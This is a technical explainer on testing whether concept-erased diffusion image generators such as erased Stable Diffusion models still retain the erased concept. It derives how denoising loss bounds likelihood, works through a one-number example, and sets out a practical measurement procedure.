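# Denoising loss and likelihood as tests of what erased diffusion models still know

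## What is an erased diffusion model, and how is erasure usually checked?

Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a class of object, an artist's style or nudity. Most of these generators are text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture by removing noise step by step. The usual subject is Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. It learned explicit scenes and the styles of living artists from its training data, which consisted of billions of captioned images scraped from the web.

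Filtering a concept out of the training data and retraining the model takes a lot of compute. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) puts the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers filtered out explicit images, at 150,000 GPU-hours. Researchers therefore edit an existing model, and they nearly always judge the edit by the images the model then generates. But a model may stop generating a concept without having lost it. One way to test for this is to give the edited model real images of the concept and measure its denoising loss on them or the likelihood it assigns to them.

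### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

Training starts by spoiling a real image with a known amount of noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mix an image $x_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ like this:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ (alpha-bar) is the share of signal variance that remains at step $t$, and it sets the noise level. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$ the mixture has about 0.95 parts image to 0.32 parts noise and looks roughly like a grainy photograph. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$ it has 0.1 parts image to 0.995 parts noise and looks like static to a person.

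A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy image and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise, called the noise prediction. Training lowers the denoising loss, which is the mean squared error between the noise that went in and the noise prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

To separate noise from an image, the network needs information about what images look like, which it can only get from its training data. The loss on a particular image might therefore be evidence of what the network has learned. Ho and colleagues also showed that the loss is a reweighted form of a bound on the image's negative log-likelihood, so it is related to the probability the model assigns to that image.

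To generate an image, a sampler runs the process in reverse. It begins with an array of random noise (the starting noise), feeds it to the network, subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, usually adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats until a clean image remains. The original method took 1,000 steps, and 50 is now common.

Stable Diffusion does all of this in a compressed space. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that people cannot perceive, and a network working on raw pixels wastes effort on them. So they first train an encoder that shrinks the image to a smaller array $z$, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. Diffusion happens only on the latents. A denoising loss from Stable Diffusion, and any likelihood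 derived from it, therefore applies to the compressed image.

The prompt enters the model through cross-attention layers. In these layers, each region of the noisy latent produces a query, each word of the prompt produces a key and a value, and the region takes in the values of the words whose keys match its query. Several erasure methods edit these layers.

The same network also works without a prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, arrange this by blanking the prompt at random during training. For any noisy latent $z_t$ there are then two noise predictions: a conditional one, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)$, made with the prompt $c$, and an unconditional one, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$, made with an empty prompt. At generation time the sampler combines them:

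$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the prompt's effect on the prediction, and the guidance scale $s$ sets its strength. At $s = 1$ only the conditional prediction is left. Values well above 1 are normal; Gandikota and colleagues used 7.5 when they compared image quality. Ho and Salimans motivate the bracket with Bayes' rule. A model of both $p(z \mid c)$ and $p(z)$ contains an implicit classifier, $p(c \mid z) \propto p(z \mid c)/p(z)$, and guidance pushes towards images that this classifier confidently matches to the prompt. Ho and Salimans add that this holds exactly only for perfect predictions, which a trained network doesn't make.

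### How erasure methods edit the model

The best-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, turns guidance against the concept. Gandikota and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original network, $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$, and fine-tune a second copy until its prediction for the concept's name matches this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

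This is the guidance formula with $s$ set to $-\eta$, so the concept's name now pushes the image away from the concept. The method needs only the name, not images. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights and is suited to erasing artists' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining weights and is suited to erasing nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Concept ablation replaces the concept with a substitute. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train the network so that its prediction for "Grumpy Cat" matches its prediction for "cat", or its prediction for Van Gogh paintings matches its prediction for paintings in general. A prompt that names the concept then produces an ordinary member of the wider category.

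Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, has a similar effect without any training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve a least-squares problem for new versions of the cross-attention matrices that turn words into keys and values. The new matrices map the concept's name to the original output for another word (such as "art") or for the empty prompt, while preserving the outputs for a list of other concepts. The edit takes under a minute.

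Gradient ascent, the bluntest approach, raises the denoising loss on images of the concept, where ordinary training would lower it. Kumari and colleagues tried it as a baseline and found that it damaged neighbouring concepts, and *ReTrack* (2025) reports that it often makes a model forget data it should keep.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds a term to the guidance formula at generation time that steers the output away from a written description of unwanted content. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the term out.

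Researchers now apply erasure to newer architectures and to video, as in *EraseAnything++* (2026), but much of the testing, including work from November 2026, still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### The usual check

Researchers usually check erasure by prompting the edited model for the concept, running a classifier on the generated images, and reporting the share that show the concept. To test object erasure, Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to make ten edited models, each with one everyday class erased. They generated 500 images per class from prompts of the form "an image of a church" and labelled them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On average, the classifier found the requested class in 78.2% of the original model's images and 12.6% of images from the models edited to erase it.

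Results varied widely around this average. Accuracy on French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, while accuracy on churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, apparently because the edit removed the crosses but left the buildings. The original model scored 15.6% on cassette players, so there was little accuracy to lose when it dropped to 0.6%. Testers also report how erasure affects other concepts. Here, accuracy on the nine classes meant to be kept fell from 78.2% to 63.2%.

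The test for erasure depends on the concept. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected from real users, and counted the images in which a nudity detector found exposed body parts. The count fell from 796 to 134 after erasure. For styles, they asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that an image came from a given artist. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21, and those made after erasure with ESD-x averaged 1.12. Kumari and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to check whether each image better matched the erased concept or its substitute.

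The resulting percentage depends heavily on the prompts. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, found nudity in 14.1% of Safe Latent Diffusion's images on the sexual-content prompts from I2P and in 85.5% on explicit prompts. The unedited model produced nudity in 88.2% of its images on the explicit prompts, so the safeguard did almost nothing there. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark covering five erasure methods, adds indirect descriptions of the erased concept to the usual direct prompts, and the methods struggled with them.

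The measured rate of nudity also depends on the detector. When Zhu rescored images with a CLIP-based detector, it flagged 29% to 99% of them, depending on the model, where the usual nudity detector had flagged 0.8% to 18%. Both detectors ranked the erasure methods in the same order, so a claim that one method suppresses more than another is better supported than any single percentage.

### What a clean result leaves open

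Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ran this check on seven erasure methods and 13 concepts in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* Under ordinary prompts, the classifier detected the erased concept in at most 4.4% of images for any method, so all seven pass. But a model with "dog" erased typically responds to a request for a dog with a coherent picture of something else, as an unedited model does when given a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk". The unrelated picture looks the same whether the model no longer knows what a dog is or has only learned to generate something else when the prompt contains the word.

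Lu and colleagues call these two possibilities guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. In avoidance, the edit steers generation away from a concept that the model still represents, so the concept may come back through some other input. In destruction, the edit lowers the likelihood the model assigns to the concept itself. The prompt may still steer generation towards dogs, but the model no longer makes dog images probable, so generation ends at some likely neighbour. They expect destruction to resist attacks better and to do more harm to related concepts. They also warn that the split isn't absolute, because some methods look like destruction under one probe and like avoidance under another.

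Image counts can even rank models' knowledge in the wrong order. On the nudity prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417 images with exposed body parts, while the ESD model, made from a model trained on unfiltered data, produced 134. The filter surely missed some material, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, if a low count meant little knowledge, the ESD model would know less about nudity despite having seen more of it. The simpler reading is that ESD taught the model to avoid generating nudity. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that a concept's absence from the outputs does not establish its removal from the model.

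The cleanest benchmark would be a retain-only model, trained on the same data with the concept left out. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) defines ideal unlearning as matching a model retrained without the unwanted data. But a concept like nudity appears in an unknown share of a few billion images, so nobody can assemble that training set exactly, and retraining for every concept someone wants removed would be too expensive.

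### Three meanings of "retained knowledge"

"The model still knows the concept" can mean different things. One meaning is that some prompt or other input can make the model produce the concept. The usual check tests this only for the prompts that the tester tried.

It can also mean that the model can distinguish the concept from others. Given a noisy photograph of a church, the model should predict the noise better with the prompt "a church" than with "a petrol station". This test uses the implicit classifier of Ho and Salimans, and it depends only on the comparison between prompts.

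Or it can mean that the model assigns high probability density to images of the concept. This involves no comparison with another prompt, and the prompt can even be empty.

A model can lose one of these abilities and keep another. Safe Latent Diffusion suppresses nudity for some prompts without changing any weights, so any score that leaves out the safety term stays the same. An edit could also raise the loss on church photographs by an equal amount under every prompt. The photographs would become less likely, but the classifier would give the same results because it compares the losses between prompts. If concept ablation makes "Grumpy Cat" behave just like "cat", the name no longer picks out that animal, but with an empty prompt the network may still assign its photographs as high a likelihood as before.

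Which meaning of "erased" matters depends on how the model is released. A company that runs the model behind its own website mostly cares about what ordinary prompts produce, while someone publishing the weights has to consider inputs that nobody has tried yet.

### Why use images the model did not make

A generation-based test can only reveal the network's predictions on inputs that the sampler reaches. If the edit diverts the sampler in the first few steps, the later steps never involve a half-formed church, so the final images don't show what the network would have predicted for one. Generating more images helps only to a degree. Zhu notes that zero detections in $N$ images put the detection rate below about $3/N$, which is 0.2% for 1,500 images, but a rate below that could still be well above zero.

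A density-based test uses real images instead of generating new ones. The tester takes a photograph of a church, for example, adds noise at a chosen level, and compares the network's noise prediction with the added noise. The test needs no classifier to decide whether a picture shows a church, and it gives a number even for a concept that the sampler would never reach. The photographs should be held-out concept images, which played no part in training or editing the model, because a low loss on a training photograph might only mean that the network had memorised it.

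## What does the denoising loss say about an image's likelihood?

An image's likelihood is the probability density that the model's full generation process assigns to it. A denoising loss is measured at a single noise level, but adding up the losses at all noise levels, with the right weights, gives an upper bound on the image's negative log-likelihood, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the network. Neither the loss at one noise level nor the unweighted average used in training gives this bound.

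### From the loss to a bound on the NLL

Generation takes $T$ small random steps from noise $x_T$ to an image $x_0$. Countless noisy paths can end in the same photograph, and the photograph's density is the total over all of them:

$$p(x_0) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\; dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

Nobody can compute this integral for images. But most paths contribute next to nothing, and the ones that matter should resemble the paths that come from adding noise to the photograph, which are easy to sample. Let $q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$ be the distribution of those noising paths. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

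$$-\log p(x_0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}{p(x_{0:T})}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The gap between the two sides is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between two densities, which is zero only when they match. Here it compares the noising paths with the paths the model would take to reach the photograph.

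*Variational Diffusion Models* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2021) splits the bound into a prior loss, a reconstruction loss and a diffusion loss. The prior loss is the mismatch between the fully noised photograph and pure noise, which Ho and colleagues put at about 0.00001 bits per dimension in their models. The reconstruction loss measures how poorly the model predicts the final image from a barely noisy one. The diffusion loss contains nearly everything that an edit to the network could change. It sums, over the steps, the KL divergence between two distributions for removing one step of noise: $q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, x_0)$, which is conditioned on the original photograph, and the model's own $p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$, which is not.

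Both of these are Gaussian. If the model's step has a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, the divergence is the squared distance between the two means divided by $2\sigma_t^2$, plus a constant. Each mean is a rescaled copy of $x_t$ minus a multiple of some noise, the true noise in one case and the noise prediction in the other. The $x_t$ parts cancel, and what remains is the denoising loss at one noise level with a weight in front:

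$$L_{t-1} = w_t\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2 + \text{constant},\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\cdot\frac{\beta_t^2}{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\alpha_t}$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is $1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$. In the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, $\beta_t$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. With $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$, the weight is about 0.27 at step 2 and 0.0055 at step 500, so an error of a given size counts roughly fifty times as much in a nearly clean image as in a very noisy one.

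Kingma and colleagues found a tidier way to write the sum. They measure the noise level by the signal-to-noise ratio, $\mathrm{SNR} = \bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha)$, which is 9 at $\bar\alpha=0.9$ and 1 at $\bar\alpha=0.5$. They also turn the noise prediction into a reconstructed image $\hat x$, by subtracting the predicted noise from $x_t$ and rescaling. Each term then becomes half the squared error of the reconstruction times the drop in SNR over that step:

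$$\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathrm{SNR}_{t-1}-\mathrm{SNR}_t\big)\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\|x_0-\hat x(x_t)\|^2$$

This is a staircase approximation to an area under a curve. A good network's reconstruction error falls as the SNR rises, so the staircase lies above the curve, and taking more, smaller steps tightens the bound. In the limit it becomes an integral:

$$-\log p(x_0)\;\le\;\frac12\int_{\mathrm{SNR}_{\min}}^{\mathrm{SNR}_{\max}}\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|x_0-\hat x(x_v, v)\big\|^2\,dv \;+\; C$$

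The constant $C$ collects the prior and reconstruction losses. It depends on the image but, in this formulation, not on the network, so it cancels when a tester compares the same image's scores under the original and edited models. Only the two endpoints of the noise schedule matter.

The reconstruction error is the denoising loss divided by the SNR. Substituting that in gives the form that is handiest for testing, which appears in Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*:

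$$-\log p(x_0)\;\le\;\frac12\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\lambda_{\max}}\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_\lambda,\lambda)\big\|^2\,d\lambda \;+\; C,\qquad \lambda=\log\frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}$$

The bound weights the loss equally across $\lambda$, the logarithm of the SNR. If a tester spaces the noise levels evenly in $\lambda$, multiplying the plain average of the losses by a single constant gives the bound. If the levels are spaced evenly in the step number $t$, each loss needs its own weight.

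### What changes when the weights are dropped

Ordinary training picks the step number at random and leaves the weights out. Ho and colleagues left them out so that training would put less emphasis on removing tiny amounts of noise and more on the harder task of removing larger amounts. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, leaving them out improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17. The bound on the NLL worsened slightly, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension.

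Kingma and Gao show that every common training loss for diffusion models is the integral over $\lambda$ with some weighting $w(\lambda)$, so dropping the weights amounts to using different ones. For the ordinary noise-prediction loss, the weighting is how often training samples each noise level. With the widely used cosine schedule, it is proportional to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)}$, which peaks where signal and noise are equal and falls to 60% of the peak at $\bar\alpha=0.9$ and 20% at $\bar\alpha=0.99$.

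They also prove that a weighting that never decreases as the noise grows still gives an ELBO, but for images with some noise added. The cosine weighting rises and then falls, so the average training loss of a model trained with it doesn't bound the likelihood of either the clean image or a noisier copy.

The unweighted loss might still be more useful than the likelihood for some purposes. Ho and colleagues found that most of the bits in their models' likelihoods go to details too small to see, so the likelihood can change considerably while the visible content stays the same. The unweighted loss puts more weight on the middle noise levels, where visible content such as the shape of a church takes form. A tester can reasonably report this loss, as long as nobody treats it as a likelihood or compares it between models that use different noise schedules.

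### A worked example with one number

Suppose an "image" is a single number and the concept is the normal distribution N(2, 1), with mean 2 and variance 1. The original model has learned this distribution perfectly, but an edited model now has the distribution N(−2, 1).

Noise mixes into the number just as it does into an image. If the data come from N($\mu$, 1), then $x_t$ has mean $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\mu$ and variance 1, and the best possible noise prediction is

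$$\hat\epsilon=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\big(x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\mu\big)$$

The network attributes part of $x_t$'s deviation from its expected value to noise. Even the original model, with $\mu=2$, can't predict the noise exactly, because a large $x_t$ might come from a large $x_0$ or from large noise. Its average squared error is $\bar\alpha$.

The edited model uses $\mu=-2$. Its prediction is always too high by $4\sqrt{\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)}$. Squaring that gives the extra loss:

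$$\text{extra loss}=\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)\times 16$$

At $\bar\alpha=0.5$ the original model's loss is 0.5 and the edited model's is 4.5. To see where the difference of 4 comes from, take $x_0=2$ and suppose the noise is zero, so that $x_t=1.41$. The original model correctly predicts zero noise. The edited model's distribution of $x_t$ is centered near −1.41, so it attributes part of the gap to noise and predicts noise of 2, which gives a squared error of 4.

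The extra loss approaches zero at both extremes of the noise level. When there is almost no noise, both models can recover the number directly from $x_t$. When $x_t$ is almost all noise, it contains almost no information about the number, and both models predict that it is all noise. The extra loss is only 0.16 at both $\bar\alpha=0.99$ and $\bar\alpha=0.01$, so a tester who measured it at only one of those levels could miss a complete replacement of the concept.

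Now for the likelihood. Since $d\lambda = d\bar\alpha/[\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)]$, the awkward factor cancels:

$$\frac12\int 16\,\bar\alpha(1-\bar\alpha)\,d\lambda=\frac12\int_0^1 16\,d\bar\alpha = 8$$

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means, which here is $4^2/2 = 8$ nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The weighted sum of losses equals this value exactly.

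For an arbitrary network, the integrated loss is only an upper limit on the divergence. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two are equal when the network's predictions at every noise level are correct for some single distribution, even if the data follow a different one. The edited model here meets this condition with N(−2, 1).

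The average NLL of the data is its entropy plus the KL divergence from the data to the model, as *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) sets out. N(2, 1) has an entropy of 1.42 nats, so the average NLL rises from 1.42 under the original model to 9.42 under the edited one. For a single draw $x_0$, the change is $4x_0$. That is 8 nats for a typical draw of 2, 4 nats for a draw of 1, and negative for a draw below zero. About 2% of draws from the concept are below zero, and the edited model assigns those a higher likelihood than the original did. Showing that a concept has become less likely therefore takes a collection of images.

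Without the weights, the loss increase for the same pair of models depends on the noise schedule. If the tester averages the loss over uniformly chosen steps, the increase is 2 with the cosine schedule and about 1.3 with the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The divergence between the two distributions is 8 nats in both cases.

### Exact likelihood through the probability-flow equation

There is a way to get a likelihood without the bound. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that every random noising process has a deterministic twin, the probability-flow equation, which moves points along smooth curves and yet gives the same distribution of noisy images at every moment. For the kind of noising that this section has used, the equation is

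$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\frac{\beta(t)}{2}\left[x-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha(t)}}\right]$$

A solver can follow it from noise to image, which is a way of sampling, or from an image back to the one starting noise that leads to it. On the way back, the solver can also keep count of how much the flow spreads nearby points apart or squeezes them together. The rate of spreading is the divergence of the right-hand side, written $\nabla\cdot f$ (this is the divergence of vector calculus and has nothing to do with the KL divergence). The log-likelihood is then

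$$\log p(x_0)=\log p(x_T)+\int_0^T \nabla\cdot f(x_t,t)\,dt$$

that is, the log-density of the starting noise plus the accumulated spreading. If a small cloud of images swells on its way to becoming noise, the images must have been more densely packed to begin with, and the integral adds to their likelihood.

In the one-number example, the flow only shifts every point by the model's mean. The original model takes $x_0=2$ to a starting noise of 0, which has a log-density of −0.92. The edited model takes it to 4, which has a log-density of −8.92. A shift doesn't stretch or compress the distribution, so the integral is zero and the starting noise accounts for the full difference of 8 nats. In other cases the integral can matter. If the data came from a distribution ten times narrower, centred on zero, the flow would stretch it tenfold on the way to noise and the integral would add $\log 10$,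 or 2.3 nats. Some tests of erased models score only the starting noise and omit the integral.

The divergence is the slow part to compute. It is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, the table of how much each output number changes with each input number. For a 512-pixel-square image, Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 numbers, so an exact sum would need thousands of passes through the network at every step of the solver. Song and colleagues therefore use the Skilling-Hutchinson estimator. They draw a random vector $r$ whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute $r^\top J r$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. On average the off-diagonal terms cancel, leaving the sum of the diagonal entries.

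For example, if a two-by-two Jacobian has 1 and 2 on the diagonal and 3 in both other places, the estimate is 9 with $r=(1,1)$ and −3 with $r=(1,-1)$. Their average is 3, the correct sum of the diagonal, though neither estimate is close to it. Each estimate takes about as much computation as one run of the network, and averaging more draws reduces the error. In their experiments, Song and colleagues used a standard solver with a tolerance of 0.00001 and averaged over five runs.

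In the 2021 paper, Song, Murray and colleagues needed around 550 network evaluations to compute one image's likelihood on CIFAR-10, and around 450 on small ImageNet images. Recent work tries to reduce this computation. Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, train a network with an extra output that predicts the accumulated divergence over a long stretch of the path, and get usable likelihoods in fewer than ten evaluations. Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026), in *StAD*, keep the solver but replace the random vectors. They start from a formula that takes little compute and gives the correct average divergence at each noise level, then train a small correction for individual images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their estimates are faster and vary less than those from single random vectors.

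Neither method looks like an easy improvement for testing erasure. Both need extra training for each model under test, so a comparison of ten edited models would include errors from ten separate fits. Better random-vector schemes such as Hutch++ and XTrace, which Jagwani and colleagues review, need no training. For each random vector in the budget, Hutch++ needs three products with the Jacobian and XTrace needs two.

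### How exact is "exact"?

*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes that the probability-flow likelihood is approximate in practice because the network's predictions and the numerical solution are both approximate.

The random and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution only if the network's predictions are consistent across noise levels, in the sense of the theorem above. Otherwise one network defines two distributions, a problem that matters more for edited models. The sum of losses bounds the NLL under the random sampler, while the probability-flow equation gives the NLL under the deterministic one. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) stresses that a low denoising loss then guarantees nothing about the NLL under the deterministic sampler.

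For ordinary trained models the problem seems mild. Song, Murray and colleagues found that the bound was above the probability-flow NLL in every setting they tried, and that whenever they changed only the training weights, the model with the lower bound also had the lower NLL. On CIFAR-10, a typical bound was 3.28 bits per dimension, compared with an NLL of 3.16. Over the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that gap adds up to about 370 bits.

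After erasure, the denoising-loss bound and the probability-flow NLL are both still well defined, but there is less reason to expect them to be close. ESD's training target is guidance with its sign reversed, and nothing in that target makes the result the correct prediction for any one distribution. If there is enough compute, it seems worth calculating both measures on at least a few images.

*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes the assumption openly. It compares an edited image generator with a retain-only model. Because exact likelihoods would take too much compute, it treats the weighted difference between the two models' denoising losses as a difference in log-likelihood. This is right if the gap between bound and likelihood is about the same for both models, because the gaps then cancel. In the one-number example, the gap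 is zero for both models, so the assumption holds exactly. For a network that has just been aggressively edited, we can only guess whether it holds.

### Latents and units

Kingma and Gao note that the theory applies unchanged to models like Stable Diffusion, with the latent in place of the image. The resulting density is over latents, not pixels. A likelihood for the pixels would need further terms for the encoder and decoder, and *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025) gives another lower bound that includes them. Common erasure methods edit only the denoising network, so these terms don't change and can be ignored when comparing a model before and after erasure. Latent densities from models with different encoders can't be compared.

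Papers usually divide the NLL by the number of dimensions $D$ and convert it to bits:

$$\text{bits per dimension}=-\frac{\log p(x)}{D\ln 2}$$

For a latent model, $D$ is the number of values in the latent, as in *Towards foundational LiDAR world models with efficient latent flow matching* (2025). Dividing by $D$ can hide large differences between models. If two models differ by 8 nats on an image, one assigns it about 3,000 times the likelihood that the other does. Over Stable Diffusion's 16,384 latent dimensions, that difference is only 0.0007 bits per dimension, which is lost in rounding. The difference in total nats per image is therefore more informative for a test of erasure.

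In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) removed individual celebrity faces from a model of faces and computed the probability-flow NLL of each removed face. The average was 1.257 before the edit and 1.442 after their main method, which preserved the quality of the model's other images. Gradient ascent raised the average to 6.844 but broke the generator, with FID rising from 30.3 to 334.3.

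### Running the test

A tester starts with held-out images of the concept and, for a latent model, encodes each one once and saves the latent. They then choose a grid of noise levels, evenly spaced in $\lambda$ if they want to bound the NLL. At each level, they draw several noise arrays and record the denoising loss for each.

A single draw gives a poor estimate, so many are needed, and how many depends partly on the choice of noise levels. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), which studies a text diffusion model that hides words instead of adding noise, found that evenly spaced levels gave less scatter than random ones, but that an accurate likelihood still took 256 or more levels. A tester who prefers random levels can draw some more often than others and divide each loss by the probability of drawing its level. Song, Murray and colleagues did this in training with the likelihood weights,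 and the variance of the loss on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.48 to 0.068.

The original and edited models should get the same noise arrays, especially when the edit is slight. If the edit in the one-number example had moved the model's mean only from 2 to 1.9, the loss at $\bar\alpha=0.5$ would go up by 0.0025, while the loss varies by around 0.7 from one draw to the next. If each model gets its own draws, it takes about 640,000 per model to bring the standard error of the difference down to half the increase. If the models share draws, most of the scatter cancels and 3,200 are enough. Real images have thousands of dimensions, which average out some of the scatter, but sharing draws takes no extra computation. The models should also share the random vectors in the probability-flow calculation.

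The loss needs to be measured twice, once with a prompt that names the concept and once with an empty prompt. ESD trains the conditional prediction to move away from the concept, so a higher conditional loss on pictures of it is close to the intended result of training. The unconditional loss shows whether the pictures have become less likely when nothing in the prompt triggers the edit. Averaging the two losses would hide this difference, so they belong in separate columns. Neither loss describes the images that users see, because those are sampled with guidance.

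The procedure is practical to run. Scoring 100 photographs at 50 noise levels, with ten draws per level, two models and two prompts, takes 200,000 network evaluations. Generating 500 images in 50 steps with guidance takes 50,000 evaluations per model. Exact likelihoods would take more compute, because one score requires several hundred evaluations, each with a backward pass.

Finally, the result needs a measure of spread. Variation across repeated noise draws on one photograph shows how precisely the tester has measured that photograph, while variation between photographs shows how far the result would carry over to other pictures of the concept. With ten photographs and a thousand draws each, the standard error should be based on a sample size of ten. Noise from the draws can also produce impossible values. Cho and colleagues' score can't fall below zero in theory, but they warn that sampling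 noise occasionally makes an estimated term negative, particularly for diffusion models.

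## How does erasure change the loss on images of the erased concept?

No study seems to have reported the plain denoising loss on held-out concept images after erasure with ESD, UCE or concept ablation. But the training targets of these methods are simple enough that we can derive how the loss should change. The expected change depends on both the method and the prompt. Studies have also made two related measurements, the likelihood of single training images after a model has unlearned them and the distance between noise predictions before and after an edit.

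### Why a changed prediction raises the loss

Suppose that, given a noisy picture of a church, the noise in one pixel is equally likely to have been 1 or 3. The network gets only the noisy picture as input, so its best prediction is the average, 2, which has a mean squared error of 1. If an edit changes the prediction to 5, the errors are 4 and 2, and the mean squared error is 10, which is the old loss of 1 plus the square of the change, $3^2=9$.

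The same holds in general. If the original network's conditional prediction $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)$ is the average noise given the noisy image and the prompt, then for any edited prediction

$$\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta^*}\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\theta^*}\|^2$$

The original model's leftover error averages to zero for every noisy image, so it can't correlate with anything a network computes from that image. Statisticians call this the orthogonality principle. The cross term therefore disappears, and only the size of the change affects the loss, not its direction.

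Because a real network is never quite optimal, the cross term does not vanish. It can have either sign, so a small edit that happens to correct some of the network's mistakes could lower the loss. The identity also holds only on average over many images and noise draws.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, apply the principle to the effect of a prompt. For an optimal network, the average log-likelihood that an image gains from its prompt is

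$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid c)-\log p(x)\big]=\frac12\int\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon(x_\lambda,c)-\epsilon(x_\lambda,\varnothing)\big\|^2\,d\lambda$$

The integrand is the squared gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions. A tester can also compute the gain by subtracting the conditional loss from the unconditional one. This gives the same result on average, but the squared gap varies less between noise draws, and Kong and colleagues generally found it more useful. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to tell an image's true caption from scrambled versions. For captions about relations between objects, using the squared gap identified the true caption 69.1% of the time, compared with 50.0% for an earlier method based on the denoising loss.

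### What ESD should do to the loss

ESD trains the prediction for the concept's name towards $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\varnothing)-\eta\,d$, where $d=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\varnothing)$ is the gap in the original model. The original conditional prediction was $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\varnothing)+d$. The edit therefore changes the prediction by $-(1+\eta)\,d$, and the identity gives

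$$\text{extra loss}=(1+\eta)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|d\|^2$$

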